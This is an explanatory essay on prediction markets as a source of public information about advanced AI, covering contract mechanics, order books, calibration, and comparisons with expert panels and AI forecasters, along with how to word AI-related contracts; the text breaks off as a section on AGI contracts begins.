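# Prediction markets as a source of public information about advanced AI

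## How a prediction market turns trades into a probability

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade event contracts, whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. An event contract usually pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price stays between $0 and $1, and people read that price as a probability. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that a price of 60 cents is commonly read as a 60% chance that the event will happen.

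*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) traces prediction markets to one that the University of Iowa ran on the 1988 US presidential election, which came closer to the vote shares than opinion polls did. In 2008, 22 social scientists urged American regulators to loosen the restrictions that kept such markets small. Those restrictions have since loosened a great deal. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), from the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, puts trading on registered US prediction markets at more than $25 billion in 2025. The two largest platforms handled $53 billion worldwide in July 2026 alone, according to a Pew Research Center figure cited in WVXU's *Prediction markets, polls took different paths to the right answers* (2026). Most of this trading is sports betting. The magazine Asterisk (2026) counted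 only dozens of markets on AI, with about $25 million traded on which company will have the top model on a given date.

Four sites come up constantly in discussions of AI forecasting:

- Kalshi is a US exchange that trades in real money under a CFTC licence. It got the licence in November 2020 and opened in 2021.
- Polymarket also trades in real money, but on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. The company matches buyers with sellers on its own servers, and programs on the blockchain then swap the money for the shares.
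- Manifold uses play money, and its users write the questions themselves.
- Metaculus is often miscalled a prediction market. It is a forecasting platform: people submit probabilities, the site combines them, and nobody buys or sells anything.

### One contract, from listing to payout

Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* contract terms have blanks for an AI company, a model and a date. With invented names in the blanks, the question becomes whether Lab A will release Model X before 1 March.

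Kalshi can list a contract about AI without the CFTC's permission by certifying that the contract complies with the law and notifying the agency. It did this in its *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) for a contract on whether a Chinese company's language model would outrank those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the *MODELRELEASE* terms, a release to only some paying members counts as a release, but a closed beta does not. Evidence of a release comes from the AI company itself, and the contract's price moves in steps of one cent.

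A new market starts without a price. Suppose one trader offers 45 cents for a Yes contract, which pays if the release happens in time, and another offers 55 cents for a No contract, which pays if it does not. The two offers add up to a dollar, so the exchange matches them, takes the dollar and gives each trader one contract. The eventual payout comes entirely from these two traders' money. A bookmaker, by contrast, typically sets the odds itself.

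Why would anyone pay 45 cents? Take a trader who thinks the chance of release is 60%. Six times in ten she gains 55 cents, and four times in ten she loses 45, which works out at an average gain of 15 cents:

0.60 × $0.55 − 0.40 × $0.45 = $0.15

Fees slightly reduce her expected profit. Bürgi and colleagues report that until April 2025, Kalshi charged whoever accepted an existing offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. At 45 cents, the fee is about 1.7 cents, so the trade still looks good to her. The person on the other side presumably thinks the chance is below 45%, so the No contract looks good to them too.

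Resolution is the ruling, by stated criteria and a stated source, on whether the event happened. If Lab A releases the model before the date, Kalshi closes the contract early and pays each Yes holder $1. If the date passes without a release, each No holder gets $1. Kalshi settles by the following day unless it opens a review. Polymarket uses a looser procedure in which someone proposes an answer, and it stands unless somebody challenges it. If it is challenged, holders of a separate digital token vote. On either market, our trader can sell before resolution. If she sells when the price has risen to 58 cents, she keeps the 13-cent gain.

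### The order book, and how a trade moves the price

An exchange keeps its unfilled offers in an order book. A bid is an offer to buy at a stated price, and an ask is an offer to sell at a stated price. The invented order book below is for the Yes contract on Model X, just before our trader arrives.

| Offer | Price | Contracts available |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 61¢ | 400 |
| Ask | 52¢ | 500 |
| Ask | 48¢ | 300 |
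| Ask | 45¢ | 200 |
| Bid | 42¢ | 300 |
| Bid | 40¢ | 600 |

The bid-ask spread is the gap between the best bid and the best ask, here 3 cents, and the midpoint between them is 43.5 cents. Leaving fees aside, every contract below 60 cents looks cheap to our trader, so she buys the 200 offered at 45 cents, the 300 at 48 and the 500 at 52. She pays $494 for 1,000 contracts with an expected payout of $600. She doesn't buy at 61 cents, because she would expect to lose money. She still wants more contracts at a good price, so she posts a bid at 57 cents. The best bid is now 57 cents and the best ask is 61, so the midpoint has risen from 43.5 to 59 cents.

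The price may not stay there. Someone who puts the chance at 50% can now sell to her at 57 cents, and if enough people do this, they will push the price back down. She has risked $494 on her opinion, and anyone who wants to undo its effect on the price has to risk money too.

How far a given sum moves the price depends on liquidity, which is how much people can buy or sell near the current price. Liquidity varies a lot even within one order book. Six days before an official inflation figure came out, a buyer in a Kalshi market that Bürgi and colleagues examined could get only $33.60 worth of Yes contracts at the best price of 32 cents, but another $3,336 worth at 33 cents.

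Yes and No contracts share one order book, since a bid for one is an ask for the other at 100 cents minus the bid price. In the example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the best Yes bid is 71 cents and the best Yes ask is 74 cents, so the best No ask is 29 cents and the best No bid is 26 cents.

Polymarket and Kalshi use different prices as the probability. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the bid and the ask, so a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 appear as 37%. If the spread is wider than 10 cents, it shows the price of the last trade instead. Kalshi's percentages are last-trade prices. The choice of price matters most when few people are trading. In early November 2026, the leading answer on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* was $1.50 to $1.75 trillion. A Yes share in it cost 68.3 cents and a No share 37.3 cents, which implies a Yes bid of 62.7 cents and a midpoint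 of 65.5, matching the headline figure of 65.5%. Elsewhere, the same page showed 68%, which is the ask, and 62.8%.

A decent argument for the midpoint is that it brings the total probability close to 100%. That market has eight possible answers, exactly one of which must come true, so the probabilities ought to total 100%. The eight midpoints add up to about 101 cents, compared with 114 cents for the eight Yes asks. Traders also have a reason to keep such sums close to a dollar, because anyone who can buy a full set of answers for less than that makes a certain profit. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimated that traders took about $40 million from Polymarket in a year by exploiting mispricings of this general kind.

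Many of the bids and asks in a busy order book come from market makers, people or programs that stand ready to buy and sell so that others always have someone to trade with. A market maker in the Model X contract might bid 42 cents and ask 45, earning 3 cents whenever one person sells to it and another buys from it. According to Kalshi's guide to market making, it generally has no view on the outcome. If Lab A suddenly announces a delay, the market maker may be left holding contracts that it bought at 42 cents and can now sell for only 10. It can also lose money to traders who know or have worked out something the price does not yet reflect, so a cautious market maker protects itself with a wider spread. When a question attracts little trading, nobody may find market making worthwhile, so a sponsor may have to pay a subsidy or a formula may have to supply the quotes.

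### From price to probability

At a price of 45 cents, anyone who puts the chance above 45% expects to gain by buying Yes, and anyone who puts it below expects to gain by buying No. The price therefore separates these two groups of traders, but it doesn't necessarily equal their average belief. Economists have argued over how close the two are.

Charles Manski's pessimistic result, from 2006, is that a market price can narrow traders' average belief only to a very wide range. Suppose that all traders have equal wealth, do not mind risk, and put everything they have on whichever side looks better. For Yes and No contracts to match up at price p, the share of traders on the Yes side must then be p. At 60 cents, 60% of traders put the chance above 60% and the rest put it below, but the price doesn't show by how much. If the Yes traders are all barely above 60% and everyone else puts the chance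 at zero, the average belief is about 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If the Yes traders are all certain and everyone else is just under 60%, it is about 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%. In general, the average lies between p² and 2p − p².

Real traders seldom stake everything on one opinion, and this is where Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied. In their model each trader maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, a standard way to represent moderate caution. Someone with wealth w and belief q then buys

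w × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

contracts, where a negative number means buying No. Large disagreements with the price bring large trades and small ones bring small trades. The purchases balance when p equals the average belief, with each trader's belief weighted by the money behind it. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, notes that the result depends on assumptions about traders that may not hold, and also that prices have predicted well in many fields regardless. The second point seems to me the more useful one for a reader of prices: theory makes the probability reading reasonable, and only a track record can show whether it is accurate.

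A price can differ from what traders believe for two reasons. First, some traders dislike risk or are buying insurance. A start-up that Model X would put out of business might pay 65 cents for a Yes contract even if it thinks the chance is 60%. Second, money in a contract cannot earn a return elsewhere, which matters more the further off the payout is.

### Volume and money still at stake

Platforms advertise volume, the total amount traded in a market over its life or a given period. Open interest is the amount still at stake. If Ann buys 100 Yes contracts and Ben buys the matching 100 No contracts, volume and open interest are both 100 contracts, and the exchange holds $100. Ann then sells her contracts to Cara. Volume rises to 200, but the exchange still holds $100. Finally, Cara and Ben offer to sell their contracts at prices that add up to a dollar. The exchange cancels the contracts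 and pays out the $100. Volume is now 300 and open interest is zero.

Volume can therefore only grow, and a large figure may reflect the same few dollars being traded many times. It still roughly indicates how much attention a question has had. The Anthropic valuation market had drawn $319,365 by early November 2026, eleven weeks after it opened. The Texas Senate race had drawn nearly $67 million by late October, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026). Most markets are small. Among the Kalshi contracts that Bürgi and colleagues studied, all with at least $1,000 of trading, the median had $8,982 staked on it, and the median transaction was $35.

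### Calibration and the Brier score

Checking whether forecasts are accurate takes many of them, because a single outcome can't show that a 60% forecast was wrong. Events with a 60% chance fail to happen four times in ten. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a market is well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 contracts priced at 60 cents should pay out. Bürgi and colleagues grouped Kalshi contracts by price and counted the winners in each group. They found a fairly good match, except that the cheapest contracts won less often than their prices implied.

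The Brier score grades forecasts one at a time and then averages. For each forecast, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the probability, and square the result. Lower is better. Take three invented forecasts:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A releases Model X by March | 0.80 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Lab B tops a leaderboard in June | 0.30 | 0 | 0.09 |
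| Lab C sells shares to the public this year | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |

The squares add up to 0.49, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.16. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, and a perfect forecaster would score zero. Most of the score comes from the third forecast, because squaring gives large errors much more weight.

Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated but have different Brier scores. Suppose there are 100 questions, half of which resolve Yes. A forecaster who answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely, and has a Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster answers 90% to fifty of the questions, of which 45 resolve Yes, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 5 resolve Yes. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score of 0.09, because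 the forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

Brier scores are hard to compare across sites because one site's questions may be easier than another's. Scores also depend on when the price is taken. A market that reaches 99% the night before an announcement will score very well but will have been little help to anyone planning ahead, so Asterisk scored prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled.

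## Deciding whether a market is the right way to learn about AI

The argument for using prediction markets to inform the public about AI has five premises:

1. Knowledge about AI is scattered among many people, and some of it is private.
2. A market rewards people for finding or revealing that knowledge.
3. The price combines what the traders know.
4. A public number gives people who disagree a common reference.
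5. Better information improves decisions.

Even if all five hold, a market may be the wrong choice. Someone who wants a probability can also pay a panel of experts, post the question on a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, or ask an AI system.

### Who knows what about AI

The idea that prices pool scattered knowledge comes from an argument against central planning. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gives the example of a tin shortage. The price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less tin, although perhaps only a handful know the cause. No planner has to collect the facts, and Hayek thought many of them could never reach a planner because they concern particular circumstances of time and place, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship.

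Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though someone then has to choose them. Whether a training method will keep working as models grow is largely a scientific question. Whether Lab A will release Model X by 1 March depends more on circumstances, such as a disappointing test or a late delivery of chips. Engineers, suppliers and early customers each know about some of these circumstances, but a panel of professors probably doesn't.

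Some of the knowledge about advanced AI is secret. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a short post on the LessWrong forum, argues that markets would help the public and policymakers track what happens inside AI companies, because markets pool public information and draw out what insiders know. The post concedes that dangerous information might leak, and that people might behave worse if they expected leaks. It also leaves open whether insiders can legally trade.

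The first premise therefore looks right for much of what AI companies will do in the next few months. It is weaker for questions such as whether AI will cause mass unemployment in the 2030s. Nobody knows the answer yet, so a market on it would mostly pool opinions.

### Why useful prices are underpaid for

A market rewards knowledge through trading profits, which can be small. The trader in the Model X example could expect to gain $106 before fees, and that is her whole reward for the research behind her 60% estimate. If the research took two days, she would have earned more in an ordinary job. Meanwhile, a start-up that saves $50,000 by planning around the release can see the market price for free.

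A published market price is a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and it is hard to keep people from using it. Traders win money from other traders, and the readers who benefit from the price pay them nothing, so traders put less work into making it accurate than its value to everyone would justify. Andy Hall of Stanford University makes this point in *Building the truth machine*. His example is AI safety legislation, where an accurate price would be enormously valuable but no trader could capture that value.

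Hall and Elliot Paschal collected the political markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that most had almost no trading. A Kalshi contract on whether New York's mayor would raise corporate taxes had drawn less than $30,000, though every business in the city had reason to care. They also estimated how much money it would take to move each market's price by five cents. They would recommend that news outlets report the price for only 1.3% of the markets, because the others would take too little money to move.

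Health markets have done no better. In 2021, Kalshi opened weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccinations, the kind experts had been asking for. According to Asterisk, they averaged $8,000 each, and no hospital system or public health body seems to have adopted them. In one market, the forecast chance that German cases would pass a certain threshold was 3%, and they then passed it.

*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* identifies the same problem with forecasting AI's effect on jobs. Few people have a financial reason to work out which occupations will shrink, and when, although students, employers and governments would all like to know. The essay proposes that AI companies, other technology firms and donors pay for markets on these questions. A useful AI market will often cost somebody money, and any comparison with a panel's fees should include that cost.

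### What goes into the price

A market price can only combine what its traders know. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* compared some science markets with the views of specialists. Polymarket gave 2026 a 34% chance of being the hottest year on record, fairly close to the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's projection of 28%. A market on whether the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic did less well. It stood at 19% after an outbreak on a cruise ship and later fell to 5%, while an infectious-disease researcher called the chance "very, very low". One plausible reason is that anyone can look up temperature records, whereas traders early in the outbreak were alarmed and had little information. Richard Borghesi, who studies prediction markets, told the magazine that they are less informative when traders lack specialist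 knowledge.

More trading does not reliably make a market more accurate. In the Asterisk data, markets with more trading were more accurate only if they lasted at least 90 days. This may be because heavily traded markets are often on entertaining subjects, which attract less informed traders, or because a few people placed most of the bets.

### A number that both sides can use

In January 2026, during protests in Iran, Polymarket gave the country's Supreme Leader about a 20% chance of losing power by the end of the month. Scott Alexander, who writes about forecasting, argued in *Mantic Monday* that this helped put the protests in context, because people who thought the protests would obviously succeed or obviously fail could at least start from the same figure.

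Prices from several markets could help people find where they disagree about AI. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes separate contracts on what AI systems can do and on employment. Suppose the prices imply rapid technical progress but little change in jobs. Someone who predicts mass unemployment because AI is improving quickly would then learn that traders also expect rapid improvement, and that the disagreement is about how fast employers will adopt AI.

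Market prices no longer provide a common reference if two sites price the same question differently. Kalshi and Polymarket rarely list the same political contract under the same rules. Even for American elections, where the rules are simple, Hall found that only 18% of 1,826 active events appeared on both sites. A gap between two prices may reflect different expectations or only different contract rules.

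The largest disputes about AI may have no market price at all. Alexander lists questions that important disagreements depend on, including whether the AI bubble will pop, whether AI will be misaligned (pursue goals its makers did not intend), and whether building ever larger models will lead to AI with general human-level ability. Neither Polymarket nor Kalshi is well suited to these questions, because some would take decades to resolve, some are about what would happen if a government took a particular action, and some have no obvious test.

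### From a number to a decision

In *Statement on Prediction Markets*, Litan, Zitzewitz and colleagues (2007) claimed that forecasting with markets could substantially improve decisions in business and government. The signatories included Daniel Kahneman and Thomas Schelling. Nearly two decades later, large markets on world events exist. Alexander had expected them to revolutionize society, but wrote that he didn't feel that they had. He wondered whether people had yet to recognize their value, or whether the difference between a 20% and a 40% chance seldom changes what anyone does. He also acknowledged that the markets might have had benefits too subtle to notice.

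In Hayek's example, users of tin respond to its price because they have to pay it. An official can ignore the price of an AI contract without paying anything extra, so the example is little help here.

The LessWrong post gives Joe Biden's replacement as the Democratic candidate in 2024 as an example of a big political decision based on market movements. It is hard to tell whether the prices influenced that decision or just followed the pressure on him. A better test of whether a market is useful is whether someone has a decision that depends on the probability. For example, a hospital can use the Model X price if it would postpone buying AI software when a better model was likely by March. The price wouldn't help a minister who would do the same thing at 20% as at 80%.

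### Five uses, and how well markets serve them

Dan Schwarz set up Google's current internal prediction market and now runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. In Asterisk, he sorted 6,797 potentially useful markets on Kalshi and Polymarket by what a reader might use them for. The AI questions below are invented. The counts cover all subjects, except in the last row.

| Use | An AI question of this kind | Markets | Total traded |
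|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | Will an AI-run cyberattack cut off a city's power this year? | 2,821 | $3.8 billion |
| Interpreting news | After a wave of layoffs, will unemployment pass 6%? | 1,647 | $1.25 billion |
| Planning for policy | Will Congress require licences for large AI models by June? | 1,710 | $1.42 billion |
| Holding leaders to account | Will Lab A's chief executive deliver the model he promised? | 184 | $173 million |
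| Producing new information | Which company will have the best model in December? | Dozens on AI | $25 million on AI |

Schwarz thinks markets do best at monitoring risks. During the 2026 Iran war, for example, energy traders and shipping companies had an obvious use for constantly updated odds. But a story must already be big to attract enough traders, so he expects markets to track known risks rather than detect new ones. A market on AI-run cyberattacks might show whether that known danger was growing, but it would be unlikely to give the first warning of an unfamiliar one.

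Elsewhere, much of the money goes to questions that other sources already answer or that few decisions depend on. US interest rates, which futures markets and professional economists already forecast, accounted for 85% of the trading in markets for interpreting news. Two-thirds of the trading on leaders' accountability concerned the Epstein files. Schwarz is more impressed by 196 tariff markets, which businesses could act on. He can imagine strong demand for better information about AI, but he thinks the existing AI markets aren't good enough to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation.

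He also doesn't count a market as producing new information if it only makes private information public. That seems too strict for AI, where exposing private information is a large part of the benefit hoped for in the LessWrong post. A legislator who infers from a falling price that Lab A has run into trouble has learned something, even if Lab A's staff already knew.

### Panels, platforms and AI forecasters

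| Method | Cost | Speed | Reasons given | Access to private knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Free to read, but may need a sponsor | Continuous once trading is active | None in the price | Pays people to act on what they know |
| Expert panel | Fees and staff, sometimes over $10,000 for one forecast | A week or more | Yes | Whatever members choose to share |
| Forecasting platform | Prizes and staff | Continuous once people take part | Often | Small rewards for using it |
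| AI forecaster | A few dollars | Minutes | Yes, with sources | Very little |

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people and machines predict, runs a standing panel on AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes the panel as a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). FRI has also surveyed leading economists, AI experts and superforecasters about AI's economic effects, and the AI experts tended to expect faster growth than the economists. The survey shows which groups disagree, so a reader can look into why, while a market would have combined their views into one price.

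*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* criticizes the survey because the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paid the economists to take part, but they had essentially nothing at stake in their answers. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviewed forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, pandemics and other dangers. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so Hayek's problem of choosing the experts may be less serious than it looks.

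A platform can reward accuracy without asking anyone to bet. Metaculus's tournament on AI and jobs offers $30,000 in prizes for accuracy and $5,000 for good comments, and paid forecasters from the top 0.2% of Metaculus users publish their reasoning. The sponsor knows the cost in advance, and no participant can lose money. But a person with one valuable piece of knowledge gets only a share of the prize money for it, while in a market with enough money on the other side, the same person could bet heavily.

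AI forecasters are usually ordinary language models such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that makes them research a question at length. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. Its answer, 7%, took five minutes, cost $8, and came with an explanation and 212 cited sources. A rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

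### How AI forecasters compare with people and with prices

The best AI systems now predict the answers to short-term questions about as well as strong human forecasters. Metaculus (2026) compares AI systems with its Pro Forecasters, a selected group of its strongest human predictors, in a continuing contest called FutureEval. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported in December that ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from a gap of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Two equally good teams would differ by at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time, so the result is effectively a tie. The choice of AI system matters a great deal, though. A team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12 points.

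Bots have done well in other contests too. A bot won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup in September, and other bots came second and fifth. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he wrote that they are now close.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) makes a similar claim in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, based on its own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024. They also came from superforecasters who worked largely alone, although research has found that superforecasters do better in teams. FRI acknowledges that the forecasts' age is a problem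 and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

Beating a market price is harder. ForecastBench shows its entrants a recent market price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The top AI system, from the company Cassi, and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. On a scale where answering 50% every time scores 50, ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71.

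This is somewhat weaker evidence for markets than it sounds. The prices came from INFER, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, and only Polymarket uses real money. Half of the prices were also within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for improvement. Still, an AI forecast may rely heavily on a market. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market on interest-rate decisions, and the system's explanations cited Polymarket and another market-based tracker.

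People can also use more than one source. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) reports that a system called AIA Forecaster was less accurate than prices in active markets, but that combining the two was more accurate than using prices alone. AI systems have also made money trading on Kalshi. A system can do this even if its forecasts are less accurate than prices on average, because it can trade only when it thinks the price is wrong.

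These forecasters may be especially bad at predicting AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also by Alexander, notes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it year after year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving, within the year, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics. Alexander counts this as a failure. Some experts reply that these failures are one large error, since AI abilities tend to rise together. In either case, traders who reason the same way, or who consult the same AI systems, would make the same mistake.

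### Just ask the experts, or an AI?

Schwarz would mostly ask an AI instead of using a market. Besides a probability, people usually want the history, a chance to ask follow-up questions, and advice on what to do. A chatbot can offer all of this, even on subjects too vague for a contract, and it doesn't need bettors or a ruling on who won. Schwarz sells AI forecasts, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A panel has many of the same advantages, and its members can explain why they disagree.

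Hall gives two reasons to keep markets even if AI systems become excellent forecasters. One is that markets direct effort. An AI could work on endless questions, and it can look for prices that seem wrong to find where work would be profitable. This is true, but work is most profitable where people bet the most money, and most of that money is on sport. An official who already knows her question can put it to an AI for $8 and doesn't need a market to direct effort to it.

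His other reason seems much stronger. An AI forecaster reads what people have published, plus whatever data its owner buys. It can't read about a surprising ability that an engineer noticed yesterday and told nobody about. A market gives her a reason to trade on what she noticed, if she may lawfully do so. A panel could invite her, but its organizers would first have to know that she had something to tell.

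Schwarz himself thinks markets have one lasting advantage, which is that everyone can see the same price and newspapers can report it, whereas a conversation with a chatbot is private. An institute could publish an AI's forecasts, but on questions about AI companies, the forecaster may run on a model made by one of those companies, and people who distrust that company have a reason to distrust the forecast.

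A market on an AI question is worth choosing when most of these conditions hold:

- People whom the asker couldn't identify or persuade to talk know something relevant, and at least some of them may trade on it.
- A public fact will settle the question fairly soon.
- Someone's decision depends on the probability, and a bare number is enough for it.
- Many people need the same number, especially people who don't trust one another's experts.
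- No existing market or official forecast already answers the question.
- Traders will come for their own reasons, or the answer is worth more to a sponsor than the cost of attracting them.

The Model X contract does well on this list if enough businesses are planning around the release. A question about unemployment in 2035 does badly, and a government would probably learn more from a panel that explains its disagreements. In both cases, an $8 AI forecast is cheap enough to buy first. If the forecast's reasoning depends on something that Lab A hasn't published, such as whether Model X passed its safety tests, a market may add useful information.

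## Choosing and wording a question about AI

The Model X contract is easy to settle because its terms define a release and name the source of evidence. Many questions people care about, such as whether AI will take their jobs, have no such terms. Someone who wants a market on one of these questions has to choose a checkable event to stand in for it, and the price will be a forecast of that event only.

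### What people trade on now

Most AI markets are about which company has the top model, when a company will release a new one, or when it will go public. This is based on Kalshi figures for 14 August 2026, reported in the Brazilian newspaper Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão já negocia US$8,7 milhões* (2026).

| Question | Price | Total traded |
|---|---|---|
| Which company will have the best AI on 31 December 2026? | Anthropic 66%, OpenAI 15%, xAI 9% | $8.72 million |
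| Will Anthropic release Mythos, a restricted model, to the public before 2027? | 17% | $1.9 million, all dates |
| Will Google release Gemini 3.5 Pro by the end of August? | 27% | $490,000, all dates |
| Will Anthropic or OpenAI go public first? | Anthropic 90% | $330,000 |

Betting on IPOs grew in the autumn. By 28 October, a Polymarket contract on when Anthropic would go public had drawn $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*. Traders on Kalshi could also bet on which bank would lead the offering.

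Contracts on a company's value can show how traders expect a policy to affect it. Alexander's *Mantic Monday* discusses a Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would reach a $500 billion valuation in 2026. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American company. The contract's price fell from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%, so traders apparently expected little lasting damage.

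### Which company has the best model?

Kalshi settles its best-AI contract with LM Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor reads answers from two unnamed models, votes for the better one and then learns which models wrote them. LM Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method similar to the Elo ratings used in chess. Beating a strong model raises a score more than beating a weak one. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

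1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 100 points therefore wins about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points wins about 51.4%.

Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract first ranks models by a column called Rank (UB), which gives first place to every model that no other model has clearly beaten, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If several models share first place, the one with the highest score wins. No model can clearly beat the one with the highest score, so in practice the highest score always wins. The contract could therefore pay people who bet on a company whose model leads by only two points, a difference that hardly any user would notice.

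Under the rules in Solflare's listing of the Kalshi contract, *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, traders must also remove "style control", an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Without this adjustment, a model can gain points because voters like long or attractive answers.

Schwarz writes that AI experts don't consider LM Arena a credible measure, because it relies on visitors' votes rather than scores on objective tasks. The votes show which answers people like, but a visitor may be unable to tell whether a long proof is correct. The ability to write correct proofs is closer to what a government would want to track.

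A policymaker would learn little from the contract even if the leaderboard were perfect. The payout depends only on the order of the companies, so it is the same whether all their models improve enormously or none improve at all. Government action can also affect the order. In June, the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5, and the company had to withdraw the model until 1 July. A falling price for Anthropic might therefore reflect weaker research or a hostile government. These problems don't bother bettors, who get a familiar contest with frequent news and an undisputed ranking. Kalshi also runs weekly versions, which Schwarz thinks cover too short a period to help with any decision.

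Arena scores only compare models with one another, so a contract on the highest score that any model will reach is less useful than it sounds. One such contract, Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, had also attracted little interest, with $95,000 traded in total and $38 in the previous day. Some other leaderboard markets hardly have a price, because buyers and sellers are so far apart. Orrery's *Will xAI have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?* displayed a probability of 51%, with a gap of 84 cents between the bid and the ask. If 51 cents was the midpoint, buyers were offering 9 cents and sellers wanted 93.

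### Four tests of a workable contract

The appendix to *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* sets out four requirements:

- Verifiability: people can check the result objectively. A contract on whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double by 2030 fails, because nobody can observe what caused the sales.
- Stability: someone will keep publishing the same figure, measured in the same way, until the contract ends. A statistic that one company discloses voluntarily fails.
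- Robustness to gaming: a trader can't cheaply change the outcome. A few million dollars might distort the sales of one product.
- Attention: enough people care about the question to trade on it.

The essay favors questions about official employment in an occupation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes yearly estimates of employment and wages for about 830 occupations, so a contract could pay out if the number of bookkeepers fell below a stated level. Anyone could look up the answer, and no trader could afford to hire or fire enough bookkeepers to change it. The series is fairly stable, although BLS draws on three years of survey responses for each estimate, so a sudden collapse may show up slowly. The weak point is trader interest, since unemployment contracts have so far attracted too few traders, but the essay considers this fixable.

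A contract on employment also can't separate AI's effect on jobs from other causes. This may not matter to a student choosing a course, who needs to know whether there will be work for bookkeepers. But a legislator considering a tax on AI needs to know the cause of any change in employment, which the contract's price doesn't show.

### A benchmark score can have two values

A benchmark is a standard set of test problems for AI systems. The same essay suggests contracts on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Suppose one such contract would pay out if any model scored at least 99% by the end of September 2026.

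On 3 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and news outlets reported different scores for it. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* gave the score as 99.9%, while УНІАН's *OpenAI випустила модель GPT-6 Astra, яка наблизила ШІ до людського рівня* gave 98.6%. If a contract's threshold had fallen between those scores, holders of Yes and No would both have had a good case. The contract needed to name the page where the official score would appear and the harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, because a better harness can raise a model's score. It makes sense to use the same harness for every model when comparing companies, but someone worried about what a well-equipped user could do with a model might reasonably allow any harness.

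Benchmarks are also unstable, partly because their owners revise them. For example, the FrontierMath Tier 4 score that УНІАН reported for Astra was on the second version of that set of hard mathematics problems. A contract written for the first version would have had to specify whether such a score counted. A test can also become too easy for new models within months. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 according to УНІАН, so reaching a contract's 50% threshold could have gone from unlikely to certain in one summer. Companies can also game a benchmark by training a model on similar puzzles or building a better harness, which is far easier than changing national employment.

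### What AGI contracts pay out on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work, but there is no agreed test for it. Without one, the question "AGI by 2030" easily holds people's attention but can't be verified, so exchanges have replaced it with a question about what a company announces.

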